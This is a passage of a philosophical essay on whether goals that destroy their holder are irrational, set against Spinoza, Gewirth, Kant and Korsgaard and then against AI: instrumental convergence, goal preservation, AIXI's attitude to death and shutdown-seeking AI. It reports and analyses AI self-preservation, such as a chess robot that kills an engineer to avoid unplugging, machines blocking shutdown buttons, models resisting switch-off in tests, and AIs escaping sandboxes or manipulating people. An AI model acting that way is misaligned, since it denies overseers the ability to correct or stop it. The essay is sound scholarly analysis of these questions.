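Long before Rand described living things as directed by nature towards their own survival, the Dutch philosopher Spinoza defended a similar view in his *Ethics* (1677). He claimed that only an external cause can destroy a thing. The definition of a thing says what the thing is, he argued, so it cannot contain anything that would destroy the thing. He inferred that each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to go on existing.

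Spinoza knew that people kill themselves, but he attributed suicide to causes outside them. Someone may twist a man's hand and force him to drive a sword into his own heart. A tyrant may order him to open his veins, as the emperor Nero ordered the philosopher Seneca, and he may obey to avoid a greater evil. Or hidden external causes may affect his imagination and body so deeply that he takes on a new nature, contrary to his old one.

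If Spinoza was right, no agent has a self-destroying goal purely by its own nature. But a thing's nature may include a process that ends it. A time bomb explodes when its own clock runs down, and the paperclip machine takes itself apart because of the goal that guides everything else it does. Spinoza could reply that the engineers who built the bomb and the machine are the external cause. By that standard, though, a person's love of life also has an external cause, since nobody creates their own nature. It would then be unclear why staying alive expresses a person's nature any more than dying for a friend does.

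The claim also concerns what things do, so it needs a further premise to support a conclusion about what it is rational for them to do. Spinoza supplied one by identifying virtue with preserving one's own being under the guidance of reason. But someone who doubts that a rational agent must put its own survival first has no reason to accept that premise.

### Gewirth's necessary goods

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do without any theory of nature. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he starts from what agents must accept, from their own point of view, simply because they act for purposes. The beginning of his argument goes like this:

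1. I do something for a purpose, E.
2. So I regard E as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act for E, or for any other purpose.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.

The agent only has to think E is "good" in the sense of being worth pursuing, by whatever standard, moral or not, leads the agent to pursue it. Gewirth uses "freedom" to mean controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes the conditions people need to act successfully, the most basic of which are life, physical integrity and a certain mental balance.

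Gewirth then argues that agents must claim a right to freedom and well-being, and must therefore admit that every other agent has the same right. Many critics attack this step. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, objected that needing something does not give anyone a right to it. But an argument against self-destroying goals could omit the claim about rights. If every agent must regard their own life as a necessary good, then people who pursue a goal that will kill them seem to give up something they are committed to keeping.

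Whether agents are committed to staying alive depends on what they need their lives for. The prisoner who refuses food so that the government will release hundreds of innocent people after his death needs enough freedom to go on refusing and enough clarity of mind to stick to his decision. Gewirth's argument explains why he has to object if the guards drug him, but it does not give him a reason to eat. If the guards force-feed him, they protect his life by taking away his freedom, and Gewirth's premises do not imply that he must prefer his life to his freedom.

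A follower of Gewirth could reply that people have many purposes, and will come to have more, and that they need life and freedom for all of them. Someone who dies for one purpose loses the ability to pursue the rest. This matters a great deal for most people, and it is close to what seems wrong with the addict. But it shows only that dying for a purpose means giving up a great many others. The prisoner may think that the release of hundreds of people matters more than everything he could do in the rest of his life. The machine has only one purpose, so it has no others to give up.

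An agent can also consistently give up a good it needs for some goal in order to achieve that goal. People need money to buy things, and they buy things by spending it. It would be strange to say they fail to value money properly because they spend it, unless they pay too much.

### Kant on suicide

Korsgaard's argument belongs to a tradition that begins with Immanuel Kant, who thought that suicide was contrary to reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man whose misfortunes have made him sick of life. Out of self-love, the man makes it his principle to shorten his life when he expects more trouble than pleasure from living longer. Kant argues that this principle could not be a universal law of nature, because the function of self-love is to promote life, and a nature that used the same feeling to destroy life would contradict itself.

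Few philosophers now find this argument convincing. A feeling that usually keeps people alive could, without contradiction, lead them to die in unusual circumstances, just as a fever that usually helps the body fight infection can sometimes kill. The argument also assumes that feelings have natural purposes. And it applies only to people who kill themselves out of self-love, so it does not cover the soldier.

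Kant's other argument is that people must never treat humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, merely as a means. By humanity he means, roughly, the capacity to set ends by reason. On this view, someone who ends his life to escape a painful situation is using himself merely as a means of keeping his condition tolerable until the end. In a related view, the philosopher J. David Velleman argues that love, rather than self-interest, should guide the choice to die, and that from the standpoint of love, a person's intact capacity to make this choice rationally is a reason not to make it.

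These arguments try to show directly that rational agents are valuable as ends, instead of deriving this from what agents need. That avoids the problem with the climber's rope, since Kant never claims that a person's existence matters because it is useful. But it makes the criticism of self-destruction depend on the special worth of persons, which the people around the soldier also have. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant asks whether it is suicide to plunge to certain death to save one's country, as Curtius did in Roman legend, and he leaves the question unanswered.

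### Korsgaard and the work of being an agent

Korsgaard tries to show that agents are committed to valuing themselves simply by acting. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people who value anything must value their own humanity, since they take their ends to be worth pursuing because they endorse them on reflection. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues from the nature of action. A movement is a person's action only if the person as a whole produces it, rather than some impulse within them. People can act as a whole only by governing themselves according to the principles of practical reason, so whenever they act, they also make themselves into unified agents. Nobody can opt out, because even deciding to do nothing is a choice, and so every agent is committed to the principles that hold an agent together.

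Korsgaard compares these principles to the standards for a good house. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and nobody needs a separate argument that houses ought to keep people dry. Similarly, an action that fails to unify the agent is defective as an action.

This lets Korsgaard criticize the addict, who is hardly acting at all if his craving overrides everything else he cares about. But constituting oneself, in her sense, means holding together as an agent, which is different from staying alive. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade because he has always believed in protecting his friends may be unusually unified as an agent. Korsgaard even says that violating the commitments that make people who they are can be as bad for them as death, or worse, and the soldier might violate such a commitment if he stood by and let his friends die.

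Korsgaard can rule out self-destroying goals only by showing that acting now commits an agent to being an agent later. She could point out that someone who decides to write a book is committed to remaining an agent until it is finished. But that commitment lasts only until the action is complete, and completing some actions ends the agent. Korsgaard also thinks that practical reason includes Kant's moral law, so she could condemn the paperclip machine for its treatment of other people. That criticism would apply equally if the machine used up everyone else's metal and spared its own body.

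David Enoch attacked the whole approach in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody can count as an agent without aiming to constitute themselves, someone might reply that he doesn't care whether he is an agent. He is content to be a "shmagent", who does things much like actions but without that aim. Similarly, perhaps nobody is really playing chess unless they are trying to checkmate their opponent. But a man who moves the pieces to make pretty patterns has no reason to try for checkmate unless he has some reason to play chess.

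Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that nobody can step outside agency, as they can step outside chess, to ask whether to take part. Asking whether one has a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is something agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not by itself give a player any reason to care about winning it.

Ferrero's reply works well against someone who claims to stand outside agency while arguing about it. It works less well against self-destroying goals, because an agent with such a goal doesn't need to stand outside agency. It can deliberate, govern itself by principles and carry out its decisions as well as any other agent, including the decision to end its agency. Ferrero accepts that a person can leave agency by dying, although choosing to do so is itself an exercise of agency. For that choice to be a mistake by the standards of agency alone, those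 standards would have to include a rule against ending one's agency. Not every activity has such a rule, since a chess player ends the game by winning.

Street, a Humean constructivist, thinks that practical reason by itself commits agents to almost nothing. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, suggests that she and Korsgaard both overlook an intermediate kind of influence. In his example, Igor challenges someone to a duel over an insult, partly because of what he wants and believes, and partly because he grew up in a culture of honour, which shapes what he notices and which options he takes seriously. Walden argues that such influences are neither particular values nor features of practical reason in general, but may still help determine what a person has reason to do.

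People's attachment to their own lives may be something like this. It seems to run deeper than an ordinary preference, and most people never seriously consider many of the options it rules out. If Walden is right, it might give them reasons to stay alive that do not depend on what they currently want. But it would give no such reasons to an agent built without it, and people may have other influences that are just as deep. Igor, for example, is going to a duel because of his sense of honour.

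## Whether a rational agent may, or must, drop a goal that will destroy it

Even if it is not irrational to have a self-destroying goal, it might be irrational to keep one after seeing where it leads. Suppose the paperclip machine has used up all the other metal and is about to start on its own body. It could carry on, or it could delete its goal and survive. Rationality might forbid, permit or require the machine to drop its goal. A critic who thinks keeping the goal is irrational must show that rationality requires dropping it. The usual view in writing about artificial intelligence is nearly the opposite, that a rational agent will keep whatever final goals it has.

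### The case for keeping a goal

An agent that stops wanting something will usually bring about less of it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate this with a machine that makes paperclips and is considering switching to thumbtacks. Since it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will nearly always keep the old one. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives an example in which the alternative is preserving ecosystems. The machine would apply the same standard, so it would not matter to its decision that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips.

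In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, including the preservation of their goals. This prediction may hold for some agents and not others, and Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to investigate how far it holds. But Bostrom's argument also suggests a norm, that an agent makes a mistake about means if it gives up a final goal.

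If there is such a norm, it applies to fatal goals as well as harmless ones. The machine has a reason to keep its goal until it has fed in the last piece of metal, because deleting the goal to save its body would mean fewer paperclips.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that there is such a norm. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons). An ends-rational machine might give up paperclips because they are not worth making. But people who expect machines to protect their own goals usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, and they want their claim to cover agents that never ask whether their ends are worthwhile, so they must show that dropping a goal is a failure of means-rationality.

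Southan and colleagues argue that there is no time at which this failure could occur. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She therefore never declined cake while she had the goal. They accept that it is often rational to keep a goal, because doing so usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They deny only that dropping one is irrational.

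A rule against dropping goals would have to connect an agent's attitudes at different times. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, observes that the standard examples of rational requirements concern attitudes held at the same time, and that it is not obvious whether any requirements connect attitudes at different times. Hedden, who holds a time-slice view of rationality, denies that any do.

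### Wide and narrow scope

The standard definition of instrumental incoherence also refers to a single time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends some means, and does not intend the means. Because of the word "now", the definition does not count a new doctoral student as incoherent if she knows that she will have to submit paperwork when her dissertation is finished but does not yet intend to do so. She can trust herself to form the intention when the time comes.

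As with the activist Ava, the rule that an incoherent person breaks has a narrow-scope and a wide-scope version. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow-scope rule requires him to intend the killing, but he can satisfy the wide-scope rule by giving up his intention to stay in power or his belief instead. Similarly, the narrow-scope rule requires the machine to intend its own dismantling for as long as it intends to make every possible paperclip and believes this is the only way. The wide-scope rule allows it to give up that aim and stay intact.

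Neither version forbids the machine to drop its goal, because even the narrow-scope requirement stops applying once the goal is gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* notes that giving up an end can seem more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. That is a reason to doubt the wide-scope version, but an agent that escapes the requirement by giving up its goal does not violate it.

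The wide-scope rule is less permissive if an agent cannot change its goal. If the ruler can give up neither his intention nor his belief, he can become coherent only by intending the killing. People ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, so it seems that he ought to intend it. By the same reasoning, a machine with a permanently fixed goal ought to intend to take itself apart. Michael Bratman avoids this conclusion by arguing that people have a reason to be coherent only because coherence is part of governing oneself, and that someone who cannot revise a goal is not governing himself in that respect. John Brunero replies that a person may not know that his goal is fixed, and may deliberate about it as carefully as anyone else.

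### Goals that concern later times

An agent deciding whether to drop its goal still has that goal, and critics of the timing problem focus on this moment. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will wake up on the second no longer wanting to paint the wall. She paints all day and does not press the button, and the next day she leaves the wall half finished. The critics say she went wrong on the first day, when she wanted a blue wall, knew that pressing the button was necessary, and decided not to press it. This looks like ordinary instrumental incoherence, with all the relevant attitudes present at once.

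Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the means it gives up is the goal itself. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to achieve a goal it still has.

This exception is hard to justify. If the button stopped the paint from drying out overnight, Marian would clearly be irrational not to press it. She would mind losing the paint but not the goal, yet on the first day she wanted a blue wall, and either loss would prevent that.

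The argument for the exception would also excuse irrational conduct. Fehige's dying writer wants people to read her book after her death. If she leaves the only typescript out in the rain, she will be dead before anyone fails to read it, so she will never fail to achieve a goal she still has. Leaving it there would still be irrational. Southan and colleagues could answer that she is irrational because she neglects an ordinary means to her goal while she still has it. But then her irrationality doesn't depend on what she wants later, and the same would be true of Marian, who also neglects a means.

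The critics assume that Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on wanting it. But some goals matter to an agent only while the agent has them. Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends*, says that if Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his desire for broccoli, he would shrug and plan to eat something else. If he expected them to take away his desire to survive, he would tie himself to the mast, because he wants to survive however he will feel about it later. Ronya's interest in cake is presumably more like the desire for broccoli, which may be why her story is more persuasive than Marian's.

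A little notation makes the difference clearer. Let V₀(s) be how highly an agent ranks a state of the world, s, by the goals it has now, and let V₁(s), V₂(s) and so on be how highly it will rank that state by the goals it has at later times. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that will actually come about, one kind of agent tries to maximise

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

This agent judges the whole future by its present goals, so it has a reason to protect them. Another kind of agent tries to maximise

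V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that judges each moment by the goals it will have at that moment has no special reason to keep its present goals, but it does have a reason to replace them with goals that are extremely easy to achieve. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a machine tampers with the internal counter that measures its success. They think the machine's final goal was always a high number on the counter, so the tampering did not change that goal, and its builders were wrong about what the goal was.

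An agent may also care only about the very near future. Suppose a machine can choose between two actions that will each produce ten paperclips today, but the second will also make it want to bake cakes from tomorrow. The machine has no reason to prefer the first action if it counts only today's paperclips, but it has a strong reason if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make.

How strongly an agent should protect a goal depends on what the goal is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) sets out formal conditions under which a goal gives an agent no incentive either to resist changes to the goal or to cause them deliberately. The test for the second incentive caps the value of having the goal changed at the value of keeping it. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal gave the agent a reason to cause the change.

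The critics are right that if an agent judges the future by its present goal, deliberately deleting that goal is a mistake about means unless the deletion somehow serves the goal. But agents can also lose goals without choosing to. If Marian simply stopped caring about the wall, she need not have done anything wrong while she cared, and instrumental rationality would not require her to finish it afterwards. Likewise, if the machine lost its paperclip goal just before dismantling itself, it would make no mistake by staying intact.

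### Having something to live for

To show that the machine *must* drop its goal, a critic needs a reason against keeping it. Schmidtz offers a way to find one using only means-end reasoning. He argues that a person can have a good reason to adopt a final end, because adopting it can serve an end she already has. His example is a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. She decides to become a surgeon in order to have a career, but comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a "maieutic" end, after the midwifery attributed to Socrates, because people achieve it by giving birth to other ends.

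The most general maieutic end is to find things to live for. Schmidtz thinks that people start with an instinct to survive, but that their commitment to survival decays if they have nothing to survive for. This gives them a reason to find ends they care about. Survival then becomes worth wanting as a means to those ends, so the justification runs in a circle and does not have to stop at an end that people simply happen to have.

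Schmidtz gives an example of an end that does badly by this standard. Bob wants to be high on drugs and regards being high as good in itself. The drugs would make him less capable of pursuing other goals and less committed to them. Other people could no longer depend on him, and being depended on is one of the main things that make people feel their actions matter. Schmidtz is more cautious about a chess grandmaster who is perfectly satisfied with his life, but whose devotion to chess has withered his capacity to care about anything else. The grandmaster may have less to live for than he could have had, and if he ever tires of chess he will have nothing left.

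This improves on the earlier criticism of the addict, which did not apply if he cared about nothing beyond tonight. Schmidtz could say that taking up the drug was a bad choice because it would turn the addict into someone who cared about nothing else. If the addict still wants something to live for, he also has a reason to give up the drug.

An end that kills the person need not do worst by Schmidtz's standard, although it leaves no life in which to pursue anything. The soldier may have had more to live for than most people because he cared so much about his friends. Becoming devoted to them was a good choice by that standard, even though it eventually led to his death. He might wish for an end he could go on living for and still care more about saving them.

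Schmidtz's argument also depends on a desire that the machine may not have. He acknowledges in a note that it does not work for someone with no desire to live, unless another desire, such as a desire for happiness or to avoid boredom, can take its place. A machine that wants only paperclips has none of these. Schmidtz adds that people don't need a reason to choose the ends they simply find themselves with, such as survival, but do need a reason to reject them. The machine never chose to want paperclips, so by the same rule it would need a reason to stop.

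### Conflict with other goals

People more often give up a dangerous goal because it gets in the way of other things they want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying alive may help with one goal without helping with an agent's final goals taken together. Likewise, keeping a goal may help achieve that goal but not the agent's final goals as a whole, as the addict's craving shows.

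Plausibly, an agent that knows it cannot achieve all its ends should give up at least one of them. This principle does not require it to give up the fatal one. The soldier wants to live and wants his friends to live, and he can resolve the conflict by giving up on his own survival.

Resolving a conflict does not always involve dropping a goal, either. Suppose the machine also wanted to go on existing for its own sake, and valued this as much as 1,000 paperclips. If its body would yield only 400, it should stay intact, but it could go on wanting paperclips and make more if someone brought it more metal. It would have a reason to delete the goal only if it expected to act on it anyway, as the addict acts on a craving. If its body would yield 5,000 paperclips, it should dismantle itself, and it might have a reason to delete its desire to survive if that desire could make it hesitate.

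### Changing a goal because of other agents

Miller and colleagues describe a reason an agent might change its goal even if it has no other. They represent an agent's goals as a utility function, which specifies how much the agent values each possible outcome. They argue that an agent will typically change its utility function only if it expects to do better by the standard of the old function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change.

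In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip machine realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. Parfit's stranded driver had the same problem. The machine solves it by altering itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, and later makes its code easier to read so people can see the change is real. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if the programmers switched it off.

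*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes a harsher version, in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. Whether the machine should obey may depend on which theory of rational choice is correct. Obeying might save the machine once it has received the order, but an agent known to ignore such orders might never receive one.

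A self-destructive goal could put an agent at a disadvantage in dealing with others. Suppose other agents refused to lend metal to a paperclip-making machine that might dismantle itself before repaying them. If the loan would allow it to make a million extra paperclips and its body would yield only 400, it would end up with more paperclips by visibly changing its goal so that those made from its own body no longer counted.

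But the same reasoning can make an agent more willing to die. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's suggestion that, to deter attackers, an agent might give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so would greatly harm it. The man with the bomb on Parfit's island has power over the other man because he is disposed to blow them both up. A new goal can also give an agent new reasons to destroy itself. Once the machine in the story cares about humanity, it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that will turn it back into a pure paperclip maximiser. It considers destroying itself to prevent this, and decides against it only because the risk is so small.

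The old goal determines whether each of these changes is worth making, and the agent's survival matters only as far as it helps achieve that goal. Miller and colleagues accept that an agent much more powerful than all the others would probably have no reason to change. A paperclip machine that has used up all the other metal in the world presumably has nobody left to bargain with, so keeping its body intact would only mean fewer paperclips.

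## When staying alive serves a goal and when it does not

As long as there is other metal to use, the paperclip machine has a strong reason to preserve itself, because it can't make paperclips once it is in pieces. Writers on AI predict that almost any capable agent will preserve itself for the same kind of reason. Omohundro's example, in Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, including its makers, who may assume they always can. If one engineer keeps trying, the robot has a reason to kill that engineer, since nothing in its goal counts against murder.

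This argument works even if the robot has no fear of death. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell expects machines to protect themselves given "more or less" any definite objective, and Conitzer stresses that qualification. Bostrom also qualifies his claim, writing that agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would still care about it "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*, Clark, 2026).

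Survival serves an agent's goal only as long as the agent will do more for the goal by existing than by ceasing to exist, which can sometimes be calculated. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, the weaker of which might destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control. An AI that wanted to use as few resources as possible might also do best by switching itself off.

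### When the machine should dismantle itself

Suppose the paperclip machine makes 10 paperclips a day from other metal, and its body would yield 500 more. Its operators will certainly switch it off permanently at the end of day 30. If it converts its body now, it gets 500 paperclips. If it works for 30 days and converts its body just before the shutdown, it gets 300 + 500 = 800. Converting its body on the first day would therefore be a mistake about means.

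Now suppose there is no deadline, but each day carries a chance, h, of an accident that destroys the machine's body and that day's output. Paperclips from earlier days are safe. Converting now yields 500 for certain. Working one more day and then converting yields 510 if there is no accident, so waiting is better only if

(1 − h) × 510 > 500.

This is true when h is less than 10/510, or about 2%. Planning to wait longer does not change the answer, because a machine that survives the day faces the same choice the next morning. It should therefore keep working if the daily risk is below about 2% and convert at once if the risk is higher. With a 1% daily risk, working for 30 days and then converting yields about 628 paperclips on average, but with a 5% risk it yields about 257.

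More generally, if the machine makes d paperclips a day and its body would yield B, it should wait to convert its body only while the daily risk h is below d/(d + B). Once the other metal runs out, d is zero, so any risk is a reason to convert immediately.

By the same sums, the machine in the 30-day case would make 800 fewer paperclips if its operators switched it off today without warning. If it had time to convert itself into paperclips first, it would lose only 300, so it would have less reason to resist. The chess robot has no similar way to reduce its loss.

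This kind of reasoning can show that the machine is about to dismantle itself too early or too late. It gives the machine no reason to stop wanting paperclips, because its only measure of an option is how many paperclips that option would produce.

### Rewards and the value of death

The paperclip machine's goal concerns what exists after the machine is gone. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies agents whose only goal is to receive rewards. Its main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. At each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to maximize its expected total reward, giving somewhat less weight to later rewards. It dies when it receives no more observations and can take no more actions.

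AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of zero forever. Nobody has to program in this value, because a dead agent adds nothing to its total reward.

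Adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent chooses, but here it can make all the difference. Suppose an agent has three steps left and can earn 0.8 a step by working or 0.3 a step by idling. It can also die at once. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

| | Work | Idle | Die at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Every reward lowered by 1 | −0.6 | −2.1 | 0 |

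Working scores 1.5 more than idling in both rows, but death is the worst option in the first row and the best in the second. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative and some option is worth more than zero, it will never choose certain immediate death. If its rewards are all negative, it will choose certain immediate death whenever it can. Death's ranking doesn't change if programmers represent death explicitly and lower its reward along with the others.

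It would be strange to call one of these agents rational and the other irrational. Both make the same choice between working and idling, and each correctly chooses whatever brings it the most reward. They differ only in where their rewards lie relative to zero, which a programmer might have chosen without thinking about death.

The model leaves out most of the self-destroying goals that people admire, though. An agent with negative rewards resembles someone escaping from a miserable life. The model cannot represent the soldier or the machine's last 500 paperclips, because nothing that happens after an agent's death adds to its total reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops versions of AIXI with a wider range of utility functions, which may suit such agents better.

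Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI is bad at learning how much danger it is in. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, and it cannot learn from the only evidence to the contrary, its own death. In the long run, its estimate of the risk on the path it is following falls to zero, whatever the true risk is. Its estimate may stay high for risks it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff. A paperclip machine that estimated h from its own history would have the same problem. It would find no fatal accidents there, even if the true risk were 5% a day, so it would wait too long to dismantle itself. It would do better to count other machines' accidents.

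### Random desires

Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of goals, so one way to test it is to choose goals at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. Gallow gives every possible outcome a number, which is higher the more Sia wants it, and draws each number at random, independently of the others and without favouring any outcome. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value according to these numbers.

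When Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, however different they are. So if the only choice she will ever make is between living and dying, she is as likely to choose one as the other. But some biases appear when she has more options or makes several choices in a row.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, at least if the values she assigns to outcomes are normally distributed. The expected value of an option with many possible outcomes is an average over them, so it tends to be middling. An option with one certain outcome is more often very good or very bad, and so more often the best available.

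Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose she will soon choose between A and B, but she could first alter her desires so that she would certainly choose A. If she keeps her present desires, she will get whichever of the two she now prefers. If she alters them, she will get a third outcome, which is A with altered desires. If the values she now assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times in three, because keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes and altering them gives her only one.

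For a similar reason, she tends to choose options that give her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. There is a one in ten chance that today's prize is her favourite, so nine times out of ten she will wait.

These biases do not include one toward survival. Gallow points out that if Sia is a very disruptive agent, ending her life may leave less to chance than protecting it. Favoring options that lead to more choices can also endanger her. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she will usually play, because only playing can lead to more choices.

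The roulette example is unusual, however, because the dangerous option offers more choices, whereas death normally ends them. If Sia can either be off or stay on and pick any of nine other outcomes, the reasoning about the prizes implies that she will choose to be off only one time in ten. Gallow's results therefore rule out a general bias towards survival, but they are compatible with such a bias in many ordinary situations.

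Clark replies to Gallow that shutting an agent down early sets back any goal the agent must keep running to achieve, so we can see why survival matters without drawing goals at random. But Clark concedes that this shows only that the agent has an incentive to survive, which may be too weak for us to predict what the agent will do.

### From a useful means to a likely one

An agent may be unwilling to do what survival requires, even when survival would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that something is useful for a wide range of goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find more money very useful but would not rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of getting caught. Similarly, predicting that an AI will fight its operators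 requires assuming that fighting them would not damage its other goals too badly.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simple case, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each containing several states that it can move between, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Suppose the agent values the shutdown state most. Most ways of shuffling its values among the states would make it prefer one of the rooms instead. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

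Thorstad asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland were big enough, the theorem would imply that most arrangements of values favour going there, so the danger would be easy to remove. Thorstad argues that if it might seem absurd for an agent to fall for this, since one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose. A defender could answer that the states in Dreamland are alike, while the agent's options in the outside world differ. This seems reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about which differences the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

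Thorstad's other main objection is harder to answer. An agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what most rearrangements of those values would lead it to do. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but that does not mean she was lucky to meet one of the few people who would rather help. How likely an agent is to have dangerous values depends on how it acquired its values.

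Defenders therefore need to make a claim about training, and they have some evidence to cite. Researchers trained one system to open chests with keys, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that current language models can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. This is somewhat reassuring, but a system can understand what people want without having the same goals.

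In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) argues that shutdown is difficult, and his argument does not rely on counting goals. He proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even if that means giving up something else they value. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains that one condition is that the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button. It only compares what it expects to happen if the button is pressed with what it expects otherwise. The paperclip machine in the 30-day example would meet this condition and block the button.

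Thorstad, who also wrote that paper, objects that a request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if asked. The request is also evidence that continuing would do harm, which might persuade an AI that had not noticed the danger.

A defender can reply that this evidence persuades only an agent that minds the harm. If the operators beg the paperclip machine to stop because it is about to wreck a city, it learns that they are alarmed, so h has probably gone up. By its own calculation, that is a reason to block the button or dismantle itself quickly. Thorstad accepts that agents with no concern for people would behave badly, but thinks that anyone who expects such agents needs to argue for that expectation.

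*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews published tests in which some AI models resist being switched off in staged situations, particularly when shutdown would stop them from finishing a task. Clearer instructions usually reduce the resistance, sometimes to zero.

### Making shutdown the goal

If agents resist shutdown because it interferes with their goals, one remedy is to give them a goal that shutdown achieves. Martin and colleagues suggested that an AI driven to end its own existence would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of making itself more intelligent. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers could build such AIs with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and that this goal would avoid some of the dangerous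 instrumental goals. It would also provide a tripwire, because an AI that gained a dangerous ability could use that ability to shut itself down, which would alert its developers.

An AI that switched itself off immediately would be useless, so its developers would have to make shutdown difficult. Conitzer suggests giving it a second goal to pursue if it cannot shut itself down, or promising to shut it down once it has done a job reasonably well. The AI would run inside two sandboxes (isolated computing environments), one within the other, with the shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox would be just weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it. For example, developers worried that the AI might gain free access to the web could set up a public website that let it reach the button as soon as it visited.

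Such an AI would be useful only while it failed to get what it wanted most. That is odd, but its preferences would be coherent.

Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an AI like this would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might even do harm on purpose, since people tend to switch off harmful machines. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. Conitzer's promise might help if working were the easiest way for the AI to earn its shutdown, but much less if making threats were quicker.

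An AI that wants to be shut down may still have dangerous instrumental goals. Conitzer points out that an AI that cannot yet reach its shutdown button may gather power to reach it. It might build other AIs to make sure that its shutdown had worked, or delay its shutdown while it arranged the world to suit its plan. It could also shut itself down by blowing up the world.

The exact goal therefore matters a lot. If the AI's only goal is to press the button, it may find a way to press it without shutting down, and then keep pressing to be sure. If its only goal is to be off, it may bring that about by any means. Conitzer suggests combining the two into the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. An AI whose goal was to stay off forever would have a further reason to interfere with the world, because somebody might switch it on again.

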